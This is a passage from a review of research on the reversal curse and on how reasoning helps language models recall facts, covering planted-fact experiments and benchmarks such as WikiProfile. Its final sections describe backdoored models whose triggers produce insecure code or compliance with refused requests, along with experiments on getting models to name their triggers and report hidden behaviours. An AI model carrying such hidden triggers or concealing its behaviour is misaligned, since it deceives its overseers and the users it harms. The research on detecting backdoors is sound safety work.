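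Even so, unless the paraphrased copies of the practice examples drew new names, some of the people in the test may never have appeared in practice. On average, 120 independent draws from 120 names miss about 44 of them. Practice with reasoning could have filled some of the gaps, because a trace about one person lists many others, and a reward strengthens the whole trace.

That possibility raises a concern about the test, because a rewarded trace could have included a test person's name and description, making the name easier to propose and the description easier to recall. Chaudhry and colleagues used separate prefixes to prevent such exposure with the invented animals, but not with the celebrities. They argue that it made little difference, because the single-attempt score for the celebrities was close to the score for strict reversals on the second set of animal facts, where the prefixes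 did prevent exposure. The comparison is reassuring but rather loose, since the two tests used different facts and scoring.

During ordinary training, a model gets plenty of practice at writing the names of famous people, because those names answer many questions and end many sentences. It gets almost no practice at writing a name that appears only at the start of one document. The celebrity experiment is therefore a favourable case, with few candidates, whose names the model had practised writing.

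Trace length also limits success. The free-diver trace mentions 28 of the 120 people, or 23 per cent. If other traces covered as many, chosen at random, 77 per cent of them would omit the right name, however well the model checked. At least one of sixteen such traces would include it about 99 per cent of the time. That would explain why extra attempts helped the reasoning model so much more than the one that answered at once.

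### How false matches add up

The second demand becomes harder to meet as the list grows, because every wrong candidate is another chance for a false match. The following calculation uses made-up numbers, not experimental results, to show how quickly this becomes a problem.

Suppose that a model tries N candidates in random order and stops at the first one it accepts. It accepts the right candidate with probability a when it gets there, and each wrong one with probability f. The right candidate is equally likely to be in any position. If it is in position k, the model must first reject k − 1 wrong candidates, which happens with probability (1 − f)^(k−1) if the checks are independent. Averaging over the positions gives

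P(success) = (a/N) × [1 + (1 − f) + … + (1 − f)^(N−1)] = a(1 − (1 − f)^N) / (Nf).

With a = 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Number of candidates | Accepts 2% of wrong candidates | Accepts 0.1% of wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 34% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0.45% | 9% |

A check that wrongly accepts one candidate in 50 lets through more than two wrong names on average among 120, and about 200 among 10,000. To succeed half the time with 10,000 candidates, the model would have to accept no more than about one wrong candidate in 7,600.

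Continuing to the end of the list, as the model did after finding Mullins, helps only if the model can compare the candidates it accepted and judge which fits best. It does this in the trace when it prefers Mullins to the other free-diver. If it instead picked at random from the accepted candidates, its chance of success would be the same as if it had stopped at the first match.

The calculation understates the difficulty by assuming that the model can list every candidate without omissions or repeats. But it also ignores the clues in real questions, which make the task easier by narrowing the field. If a question is about a Norwegian chess player, for example, the model can rule out nearly everyone before it starts checking candidates.

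A real model's mistakes are also not independent of each other. The question stays in context while the model recalls each candidate's description, so the model may wrongly attribute the description in the question to the candidate, as one model did with the wrong composer in the tests by Lin and colleagues. This is worse than an ordinary recall error because it always makes the candidate match the question perfectly.

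### Checking parents and children by probability

To check a candidate answer in writing, a model must recall a fact about the candidate and judge whether it matches. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) measured checking without written reasoning. They took facts about real people and their parents from Wikidata, a public database, and asked models for the child of a given parent. The children all had English Wikipedia articles, so most of the models' training text about them probably named the child first.

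Seo and Lim used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Such models rarely name the right person when asked to complete "Susana Dosamantes's child is". Seo and Lim instead put each candidate's name into the sentence "…'s parent is" and measured the probability each model assigned to "Susana Dosamantes" as the next words. They averaged the four models' scores and chose the candidate whose name made "Susana Dosamantes" most probable.

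For comparison, they scored the same candidates in the reverse direction, by the probability of each child's name after the parent's. They corrected this for how probable the name was without any parent. If a model's probabilities were consistent with each other, the two methods would always rank the candidates in the same order. For a parent p and a candidate child c, Bayes' rule gives

log P(p | c) = log P(c | p) − log P(c) + log P(p),

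and the last term is the same for every candidate. Any difference in accuracy therefore shows that the models' probabilities in the two directions do not fit together.

| Candidates | Forward scoring | Corrected reverse scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 64 names, with wrong ones drawn at random | 87.9% | 73.4% |
| 64 names, with similar-looking wrong ones | 71.3% | 55.9% |
| The models' own picks from the full list of names | 66.2% | 39.1% |

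In the first two rows, Seo and Lim always included the right child among the 64. In the last row, the models scanned the whole list and picked a few candidates themselves. The forward scan put a true child among these candidates for 80.7 per cent of parents, and the final choice was correct for 66.2 per cent. So about 19 per cent of the questions failed because the candidates did not include a true child, and another 14 per cent failed because the models chose a wrong one.

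For the Mexican actress Dosamantes, the correct answer was the singer Paulina Rubio. Reverse scoring ranked Diego Luna first, whose name the models generally gave a higher probability. The correction for this overcorrected and ranked Odiseo Bichir first, whose name is less probable than Rubio's. Forward scoring ranked Rubio first. It avoids the problem because it measures the probability of the same words, the parent's name, after every candidate.

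Reverse scoring still did far better than the 1.6 per cent expected from guessing among 64 names. This is consistent with the zero scores in the experiments with planted facts, because real families appear in many documents, some of which name the parent first, and relatives often share a surname. But forward scoring kept a large lead even when the parent and child had different surnames, so that lead does not depend on shared surnames.

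Seo and Lim's results support the idea that a model can recognise an answer in the forward direction when it cannot produce it in reverse, but they also suggest that much of this ability is lost when the model writes the check out. In one comparison, the models completed a sentence about each candidate's parent in their own words, and a candidate counted as a match only if the completion named the right parent. This is close to what a reasoning model does when it lists names and recalls a fact about each. The matches were reliable, but they settled fewer than three in ten questions. A model may assign the right parent a clearly higher probability after one child's name than after any other, and still write a different parent's name.

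The written check for these facts had a low rate of false matches but missed most of the true ones. Larger models with more knowledge would presumably miss fewer, but they would still need a separate run, or a separate line in the trace, for each candidate. Seo and Lim's data contain 8,218 children. At 30 tokens per candidate, a trace that checked them all would take nearly 250,000 tokens.

### The direction in which a model can check

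The best direction for checking depends on whom the training text was about. Seo and Lim collected another 1,024 facts in which the parent was well known and the child had no English Wikipedia article. For these, sentences that began with the parent worked better, whether the question asked for the parent or the child. The two groups of people also differed in other ways, such as when they lived, but the most likely explanation is that sentences in text about a famous person tend to begin with that person's name.

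Generate-and-verify thus works best when the missing answer is better known than the clue. A model can easily propose and check a famous child of an obscure parent, because its training data contains many sentences that begin with the child's name. An obscure child of a famous parent is hard to propose and hard to check, because the model can recall little when it starts from the child's name. The model may not need to check in that case, since it may have learned the child's name directly from text about the parent.

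Further training on reverse answers found by checking candidates can teach a model to give those answers directly. Seo and Lim trained small models on the answers that the scoring had selected. For the lists with random wrong names, a model trained on the forward-scored answers named the right child 85.3 per cent of the time without seeing any candidates, compared with 71.9 per cent for one trained on the answers from corrected reverse scoring. The small models were tested on the same questions they had trained on, so the result shows that they memorised the answers they were given, including the wrong ones, but not that they learned to reverse other facts.

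Seo and Lim also tried the Identity Bridge of Ma and colleagues on a model with 8 billion parameters, without giving it any reverse answers. The model named the right child 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for a similar model trained without the bridge. The method had been sensitive to wording and worked poorly with longer names, so one failure does not refute it, but there is no sign yet that it works on real people's names.

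### Whether reasoning ever reads a fact backwards

Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not let a model invert a stored fact directly. They suggest that transformers trained on next-token prediction store facts as rigid key-value pairs, so the key retrieves the value but not the reverse. This agrees with a finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues, including Chaudhry, that even models trained to answer in both directions seem to store a separate entry for each direction.

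The results fit this conclusion. If reasoning let the model recall Mullins directly from the Kraken, it would not have needed to go through 22 other people first, and its single-attempt score should have been much closer to that of a model with the facts in its prompt.

They do not prove it, however, because the training gave the model little chance to do anything else. The example traces followed a rule against recalling a fact from its object, so none went straight from a description to a name when the model had learned the fact in the other order. Reinforcement learning could have rewarded such a step only if the model sometimes took it. With just 30 people to practise on, it may never have done so. A model with much more practice on reverse questions might behave differently, although the lookup-table account does not predict that it would.

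In the free-diver trace, the model correctly recalls that Uriah Hawthorne composed the world's first underwater symphony. Berglund and colleagues' original data always put his description before his name. If Chaudhry and colleagues kept him in that description-first group, the recall is puzzling on a strictly one-way account, because the model produced the description from a name it had only read after it. Reinforcement learning could explain this without any reversal. It included questions whose answers the model had already learned after a description, and a rewarded trace for Hawthorne's question could have put his name before his achievement. Training on that trace would then have taught the model the name-first order.

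Even when a trace reads like guessing, the description could be helping the model find the name. The question about the Kraken is in context while the model chooses whom to consider next, and it might make the right name slightly more likely without bringing it up at once. The log-probabilities from GPT-3 showed no such effect, but that model had not been trained to reason. The order of names across many traces would show whether the effect exists. If the model is only guessing, the right name should be as likely as a wrong one to come up in any position. If the right name tends to come up early, the description is guiding the search, and the model would need far fewer guesses than the size of the list suggests.

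## Measurements of recall with and without reasoning in deployed models

Tests on deployed models measure how often a model fails to recall facts learned in ordinary training, and how many of those failures reasoning repairs. They cannot isolate one-way links as experiments with planted facts do, because outsiders don't know the order in which the parts of a fact appeared in the model's training data.

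### GPT-4 and the parents of celebrities

In the best-known test of this kind, from 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It succeeded 79 per cent of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, and it named the celebrity for only 33 per cent of the pairs. For instance, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son.

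Even the 33 per cent figure is generous. The researchers asked each question ten times, because a parent may have several children, and counted it as a success if any answer was correct. A note to one chart gives 28 per cent instead, which may be the average over the ten attempts, as that is how they scored the older GPT-3.5.

The 79 and 33 per cent also have different denominators. GPT-4 correctly named 79 per cent of all the parents it was asked for, and the 33 per cent is its reverse score on only those pairs, where its forward score is 100 per cent by construction. The reverse test therefore included pairs that GPT-4 knew only from child to parent but excluded any it knew only from parent to child. This exaggerates the gap but cannot account for all of it. If GPT-4 could have named the child in every excluded pair, its reverse score over the full set would have been 0.79 × 33 + 21, or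 about 47 per cent, still far below 79.

The gap also depends on which people are tested. The public knows Pfeiffer mainly as Cruise's mother, so most sentences that mention both probably start with him. Seo and Lim's results for famous parents suggest that the gap would have been smaller or reversed if the list had been chosen for the parents' fame.

Berglund and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. They therefore repeated the test on Llama-1 models without such training, all of which were also much better at naming the parent than the child. They still call their conclusions tentative, because they did not know what text the models had been trained on.

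### Two thousand facts from Wikipedia

A much larger measurement followed in February 2026. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact links two things, and the subject is the one the article mentions first. Each fact has ten questions: two tests of encoding, two forward questions, two reverse questions, and a multiple-choice version of each forward and reverse question. A language model wrote the questions, and a check against Google Search removed those with more than one possible answer.

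One article, for example, describes how the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. In an encoding test, the model receives the article up to the words "along with bassist" and continues it. The model must name the bassist to answer the forward question and the band to answer the reverse question.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without. A fact counts as known only if the model usually answers each of the four open questions correctly. The table gives percentages of all facts for six of the models.

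| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without reasoning | Encoded and known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

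Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in the test, and that recall is now the bottleneck. They report two ranges for the share of facts that these models cannot recall without reasoning, 25 to 33 per cent in the introduction and 26 to 34 per cent in the results. Adding the last two columns for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 gives 25.8 and 33.7, which fits the second range. With reasoning, the models still cannot recall 11 to 12 per cent of the facts.

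GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-5 but encoded fewer facts and recalled a smaller share of those it had encoded. In the Gemma family, the 1-billion-parameter model encoded 14 per cent of facts and the 27-billion-parameter model encoded 76 per cent, but the share of facts that the model encoded but couldn't recall also rose, from 13 to 32 per cent.

The figure of 11 to 12 per cent depends on several choices. Requiring a model to pass all four questions is strict, but a model gets credit for any fact it knows either with or without reasoning, even though reasoning sometimes makes it miss a fact it would otherwise have recalled. Bad questions probably explain little of the total. The researchers manually checked 237 facts on which the four strongest models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. In a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four had got wrong, they found only three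 errors.

The encoding tests could be too easy. They supply a passage of about a hundred words, and a model might sometimes work out the missing name from it without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding names from the tests that a reader could guess.

### Forward and reverse questions

Without reasoning, GPT-5 could answer forward questions about 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded and reverse questions about 74 per cent. Reasoning raised these scores by 12 and 19 points, to roughly 95 and 93 per cent, and so narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. Without reasoning, all of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones. Reasoning narrowed the gap in most models, but not in the Gemma family.

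This comparison has a milder form of the selection problem in the celebrity test. The encoding tests have the same answers as the forward questions, so including only encoded facts favours the forward direction. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all the facts and found the same pattern. Of the facts that the larger models did not know without reasoning, they failed only the reverse questions on 40 to 50 per cent and the questions in both directions on another 15 to 30 per cent.

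The gap disappeared in the multiple-choice versions, which gave four options. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

That inference goes too far, because the options for a reverse question include the subject of the article. A model can therefore check "Love and Money" in the forward direction, as the models in the tests with planted celebrities probably did. The encoding tests in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* don't settle the matter either, because they also run forwards. They show that the model can get from Love and Money to Paterson, but it may never have stored a link from Paterson back to Love and Money.

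Each open question came in two versions, one close to Wikipedia's phrasing and one in the style of an ordinary user. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between the two versions, covering all 13 models with and without reasoning, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

### Popular and obscure articles

Obscurity impaired recall more than the direction of the question did. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of articles. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the obscure ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3 per cent of the encoded obscure ones.

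Reasoning added 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 for obscure ones, leaving a gap of 12.5 points between them. A remaining gap would be expected if each extra document about a subject gives the model another cue. When reasoning about a famous band, the model can approach the missing fact from its albums, members or home town, but it may have no such cues for an obscure band.

The researchers also asked whether reasoning retrieves stored facts or infers answers from other knowledge. Models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they could not recall immediately. For facts they had not encoded, the paper again gives two ranges, 5 to 15 per cent and 5 to 20 per cent. The second fits the data better, since GPT-5 mini recovered 3.2 out of 17.2, or about 19 per cent. The difference between encoded and unencoded facts suggests that reasoning mostly helps models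 recall facts rather than infer them. It isn't conclusive, because a model that never learned a fact has probably also learned less about the subject and would have less to infer the answer from.

With reasoning, the models trained to reason gave the right answer to the same question more consistently. They would have become less consistent if reasoning had helped by making the eight answers more varied, so that one was more likely to be right by luck. The Gemma models had no such training and reasoned only because they were prompted to. Reasoning made them more likely to get at least one of the eight answers right, but they gave the right answer less consistently. The benefit may therefore depend on training a model to reason and not just on having it write more, although the two groups of models also differ in size and many other ways.

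### A hundred attempts at each question

Gekhman and colleagues looked more closely at what reasoning adds, using three models in which a user can switch it on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference comes from the reasoning trace. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which builds its questions from templates, such as one asking who wrote a given book.

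The researchers drew up to 100 answers per question and calculated pass@k. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 2 per cent and pass@10 is 19 per cent.

Reasoning gave higher scores at every number of attempts, k, and the gap often widened as k grew. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score at some values of k. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed, because enough attempts without reasoning would find the same answers. Reasoning therefore brought out answers that the models almost never gave without it.

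Reasoning does not seem to improve recall by breaking questions into steps. About 90 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified need only one fact, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on questions that need several. They had few such questions, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

### Filler text

To test whether the extra computation helps by itself, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original, and had the model answer after this filler. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

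Repeating "Let me think." helped more than writing it once, so the length of the filler mattered, and putting the model into its reasoning mode cannot explain all of the improvement. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

In one example, a model was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, it incorrectly answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it could not carry out. The model also answered 2018 after a long stretch of filler, but not after a single "Let me think."

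The paper elsewhere reports that ordinary reasoning reached single-attempt accuracy of 27.9 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 per cent on EntityQuestions. If these scores are comparable with the ones above, reasoning added 7.3 and 11.2 points respectively, while filler added 5.6 and 9.7. Most of the first-attempt gain would then not depend on the content of the reasoning. Over repeated attempts, filler of any length did worse than real reasoning traces, so the content matters too.

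Filler is unlikely to help with a strict reversal, because extra computation only gives the network more chances to use links it already has.

### Related facts in the trace

To test the effect of content, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each reasoning trace and removed those that restated the question or gave away the answer. They gave the remaining list to the same model, either in the prompt with reasoning off or in place of the trace. Both versions did considerably better than filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, the list in place of the trace worked as well as full reasoning and was much shorter.

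When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the right name with the list, even when reasoning was off, but named the seventh king with an equal amount of filler.

Some of this effect may not be priming. The researchers removed statements that tied the answer to the question but kept other mentions of the answer, because a trace may name it in passing. Some lists may therefore have included the right name among several candidates. This would help with reverse questions, because the model would only have to recognise the name instead of recalling it.

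### False facts in the trace

The facts in a trace come from the model's memory, so some are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer 41.4 per cent of the time, compared with 26.4 per cent for traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

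Much of that difference must come from the questions themselves, because a model that knows little about a subject will make more mistakes in both its trace and its answer. The researchers therefore compared traces with and without false facts for the same question. Those with false facts still ended in wrong answers more often, but the gap was smaller than in the overall figures. Even this doesn't prove that the false statement caused the wrong answer, since an earlier error in the same attempt could have caused both.

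They also estimated that keeping only traces that stated facts and got them all right would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions. A model working from memory alone could not select traces this way, however, because the selection requires the web search.

### Training a model to search its memory

Developers mostly train models to reason on mathematics and programming, which may not teach them how to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. On average, the models answered 0.8 per cent more trivia and search-engine questions correctly. Even a model as strong as GPT-5.2 improved, from 57.0 to 58.1 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Three of the four models did slightly worse on mathematics with the same prompt, which suggests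 that they were already reasoning about as well as they could on those problems.

Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training, allowing for differences in phrasing.

| Questions | Before | After |
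|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (needs several facts) | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA (hard, often obscure facts) | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The training also helped the model on other questions, but the benefit shrank the more they differed from the training questions, and the change on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Training the model to imitate its own successful traces, without reinforcement learning, raised its TriviaQA score only to 63.8 per cent.

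The trained model did not appear to search better in its new traces. They grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and where the model corrected an earlier mistake, it often wrote the right answer sooner. It may have learned from the reward which of its first guesses to trust. *Beyond Reasoning* (May 2026) pursues that possibility directly, using reinforcement learning to improve recall without any reasoning between question and answer.

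### Answers that a model recognises but never writes

A model may hold information about the right answer but never produce it, however many answers are sampled. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such cases in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers, without reasoning, to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

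Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which some score S ranks the correct one higher:

K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (number of pairs).

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to each answer. It can also come from a probe, a small classifier of the kind Allen-Zhu and Li used. Here the probe was trained on other questions to judge from the network's internal activity whether an answer is correct. On average, the probe measured 40 per cent more knowledge than the best output-based score, with the difference ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

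For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates. For 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. An answer with a 0.3 per cent chance per attempt would appear at least once in 1,000 attempts about 95 per cent of the time, so most of these answers probably had a lower chance than that.

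Generate-and-verify has the same weakness. The network contained information that distinguished the right answer from the wrong ones, but the model did not propose the right answer. Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest improved accuracy by a relative 12 per cent. Gekhman and colleagues calculate that a further 40 per cent would have been possible if the model had generated the right answers. Calderon and colleagues question how far such a probe reveals what a model has stored, and none of these models had the chance to reason.

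*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that the obstacle to recall is often the first word of the answer. The study gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three sets of English questions. Random first tokens made every model worse, so the improvement depended on which token was given.

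The first token of an answer carries information and can be a whole word, so some of the corrected answers may have been educated guesses. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct openings with incorrect ones that fitted the same type of answer and were equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct openings with more confidence. But searching for an opening without help gained the models little, because they ranked their own wrong openings higher. With reasoning, the models could also fix most of the errors that the cue had corrected, in at least some attempts. A reasoning trace therefore helps partly by bringing a model to the first word of an answer that it can finish by itself.

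### Smaller gains and newer models

Reasoning sometimes helps less. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning raised accuracy by an average of only 1.1 percentage points when the models had no documents to consult. Reasoning also made them more assertive about questions that had no answer. Across 3,404 comparisons, models switched from declining to answer to denying the question's premise 372 times, and switched the other way only 51 times.

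Questions whose answers are lists are harder still. *ListQA* (2026) covers such questions, some of which also require details about each item. Reasoning improved results on the simple lists more than on the detailed ones in every model tested both with and without it. Only an April 2026 version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 50 per cent on the detailed lists, and it did so by a small margin.

Neither study separates forward from reverse questions. WikiProfile seems to cover the most recent models with a published comparison of the two. Those models date from 2025, so it is unclear whether the remaining gap between forward and reverse recall has closed in models released since mid-2026.

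### Why high reverse scores do not show reversal

GPT-5 answered 74 per cent of reverse questions about encoded facts without reasoning, whereas models trained on planted facts answered almost none. The training data probably explain most of the difference because, as Berglund and colleagues note, a large collection of text often states a useful fact in several orders. For example, some web profile probably introduces Bobby Paterson before naming the band, and a model trained on it can answer the reverse question without having to reverse the fact.

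The reverse questions in WikiProfile also contain more clues than questions about a planted fact would. Many films could have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also names its director, Paola Cortellesi. A model can go from Cortellesi to her films and check where each one opened. The question about Love and Money also mentions Friends Again, whose former members give the model another route to the band. These clues make the questions fair, but they also provide an indirect route to the answer that a strict reversal lacks.

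The answers also favour recall, because the answer to a reverse question is often the title of a Wikipedia article, and other articles that link to it mention that title mid-sentence. The model has therefore been trained to produce the name after other text. Chaudhry and colleagues had to add text of this kind to their celebrity data artificially.

With reasoning, GPT-5 still failed the reverse questions for about 7 per cent of the facts it had encoded, so strict reversal can explain failures on at most about 7 per cent of those facts. The true share is probably lower, since GPT-5 also failed about 5 per cent of forward questions. It must have solved any other strict reversals in the set by guessing and checking.

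That limit applies to facts prominent enough for the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. We can infer little from it about a fact that appears in only one technical report or a single page of documentation, where the name may have occurred just once in the model's training data, at the start of a sentence.

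## Experiments on facts about the model itself

A model can learn a fact about itself from a document that states it, or from training that changes its behaviour without describing the change. Experiments have tested both. The models could sometimes act on a description of themselves or describe a behaviour they had acquired, but without special training they almost never named the condition that triggered the behaviour.

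### Chatbots that the models had only read about

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One, called Pangolin, answers in German. Others give the opposite of an adjective, a country's calling code or one fixed sentence. The training text contained no example replies from these seven chatbots. The test prompt gave a question in English, and the model had to write Pangolin's reply, which was correct only if it was in German.

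| Training text | How the prompt identifies the chatbot | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 copies of one description | By name | At most 6% |
| 300 paraphrases | By name | 17% |
| 300 paraphrases, with worked examples for three other chatbots | By name | 37% |
| The same, with documents linking each name to an indirect description | Indirectly | At most 9% |

The first three rows give results for the largest GPT-3, which scored 2 per cent before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues think the rise to 6 per cent was noise in the grading. Adding paraphrases improved the score, as it had for the invented biographies, but worked examples without paraphrases did not help.

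Accuracy varied widely between tasks. With paraphrases and worked examples, the largest GPT-3 always produced the fixed sentence and gave the right opposite about 70 per cent of the time, but it never answered in German. The perfect score on the fixed sentence alone adds 14 points to an average over seven tasks. Even the smallest models learned to recall a chatbot's description when asked what it does in wordings they had not seen. Most of the difficulty was therefore in acting on the description, not in retrieving it from the name.

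The last row covers prompts that identified the chatbot only by its maker or a technical feature. The model had to recall the name from that clue, then the task from the name. Some of the linking documents put the clue before the name, so the model could have followed both links in the order it learned them. It failed because it had to join two invented facts without writing them down, which models also failed to do in the two-hop experiments.

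A written trace should help with such a chain, but Berglund and colleagues wanted to know what models could do without one, since overseers can read a trace. They also compared standard prompts with two that encouraged the model to think first, and found no significant advantage from thinking first. When the prompt named the chatbot, the better of the two thinking prompts scored 42 per cent with the largest GPT-3, compared with 37 per cent for the standard prompt. With the next size down, it scored 20 per cent, compared with 29 per cent. Nobody had trained these 2023 models to reason, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

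A description that a model rarely acts on can still affect its behaviour if later training rewards what the description says. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, asking for Pangolin's film reviews in English. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 more for writing in German. Models trained on Pangolin's description answered in German 88 per cent of the time after 500 training steps. Models trained on the same data without that description never found the extra reward.

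These prompts specified which chatbot the model should play, so they tested whether a description could guide the model's behaviour, but not whether the model would recognise a description as being about itself.

### From a behaviour back to its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to name the cause of their own behaviour. Each model had a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger. For example, the trigger made one model write insecure code and another comply with requests it would normally refuse.

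The models had learned to go from the trigger to the misbehaviour. The supervised training computed its loss only on the model's responses, so the models were never trained to predict the trigger, which was always part of the input. The test required the reverse: given a request without the trigger, the models had to name the trigger. The earlier experiment with reversed instructions ran the other way, from a trigger to a response that the model had seen only described.

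Shen and colleagues call their measure awareness, though it only scores how closely a guess matches the trigger. For each request, the model makes k guesses, G₁ to G_k. Each guess gets a score for its overlap with the true trigger T, and the best score counts:

awareness = average over requests of maxᵢ |Gᵢ ∩ T| / |Gᵢ ∪ T|.

The score is the number of parts that the guess and the trigger share, divided by the number of different parts in the two combined. If the trigger has four words and a guess contains two of them plus one wrong word, the score is 2/5, or 0.4.

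After ordinary supervised training, the two models that Shen and colleagues tested most extensively scored zero, even with 200 guesses per request. Shen and colleagues then added reversed examples, which trained the models to produce the original request, including any trigger, from the response. With 200 guesses, the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042. With five guesses, none of the five models scored above 0.008 after supervised training. After further training with reinforcement learning, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00.

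Shen and colleagues attribute the initial failure to the reversal curse. Their results with reversed examples show that making the trigger a prediction target is not always enough. The reversed examples trained the models to produce a whole request when given a misbehaving response. The test instead gave them a request and asked for the trigger alone, so it lacked the cue they had learned. Shen and colleagues note that a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues had more success with reversed examples, using larger models and simpler backdoors, and suggest that small models may lack the reasoning ability to benefit.

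### Recall or search

During reinforcement learning, the model wrote a short analysis and proposed a trigger. The software then added the proposal to ten other requests, ran them through a frozen copy of the model and had a second model judge the responses. The reward was

R = (A + A × L) / 2,

where A is the share of those requests on which the proposal caused misbehaviour and L is a score between 0 and 1 that favours short proposals. The software never compared a proposal with the true trigger. It rewarded any phrase that worked, and the model trained to write insecure code found many phrases that worked although nobody had implanted them.

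This is a search with feedback, similar to generate-and-verify, except that the checks come from experiments on the model rather than from its memory. A model writing an ordinary reasoning trace cannot run a frozen copy of itself to test a guess.

The search depended on something the model had stored. Reinforcement learning failed when the model had not first trained on reversed examples. In one run with an arbitrary phrase as the trigger, the model guessed the correct phrase 13 times but never learned to produce it consistently. If that run used the paper's standard settings, the model made about 8,000 guesses, so about one in 600 was correct. A model would be very unlikely to guess an arbitrary phrase that often by chance, so the reversed examples had probably created a weak link to it. The same search succeeded with an added memory that saved and replayed promising guesses.

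The reward rose suddenly in four of the five models, which Shen and colleagues describe as the emergence of self-awareness. A lucky guess followed by rapid reinforcement would produce the same sudden rise. Each model had only one trigger, so every test request had the same right answer, and a model could score 1.00 by learning to write a single phrase whenever it received the test instructions. By the end, reinforcement learning had trained that response. The high scores therefore measure recall of an answer found through search and don't show that the model could have recalled the trigger from its original training.

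### An adapter for describing hidden behaviour

Describing a behaviour may be easier than naming its trigger, because the model has at least been trained to produce the behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested this on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. One replied in French when a certain marker appeared, and another gave dangerous recipes for one kind of food. The researchers asked each model 100 general questions about itself five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the behaviour.

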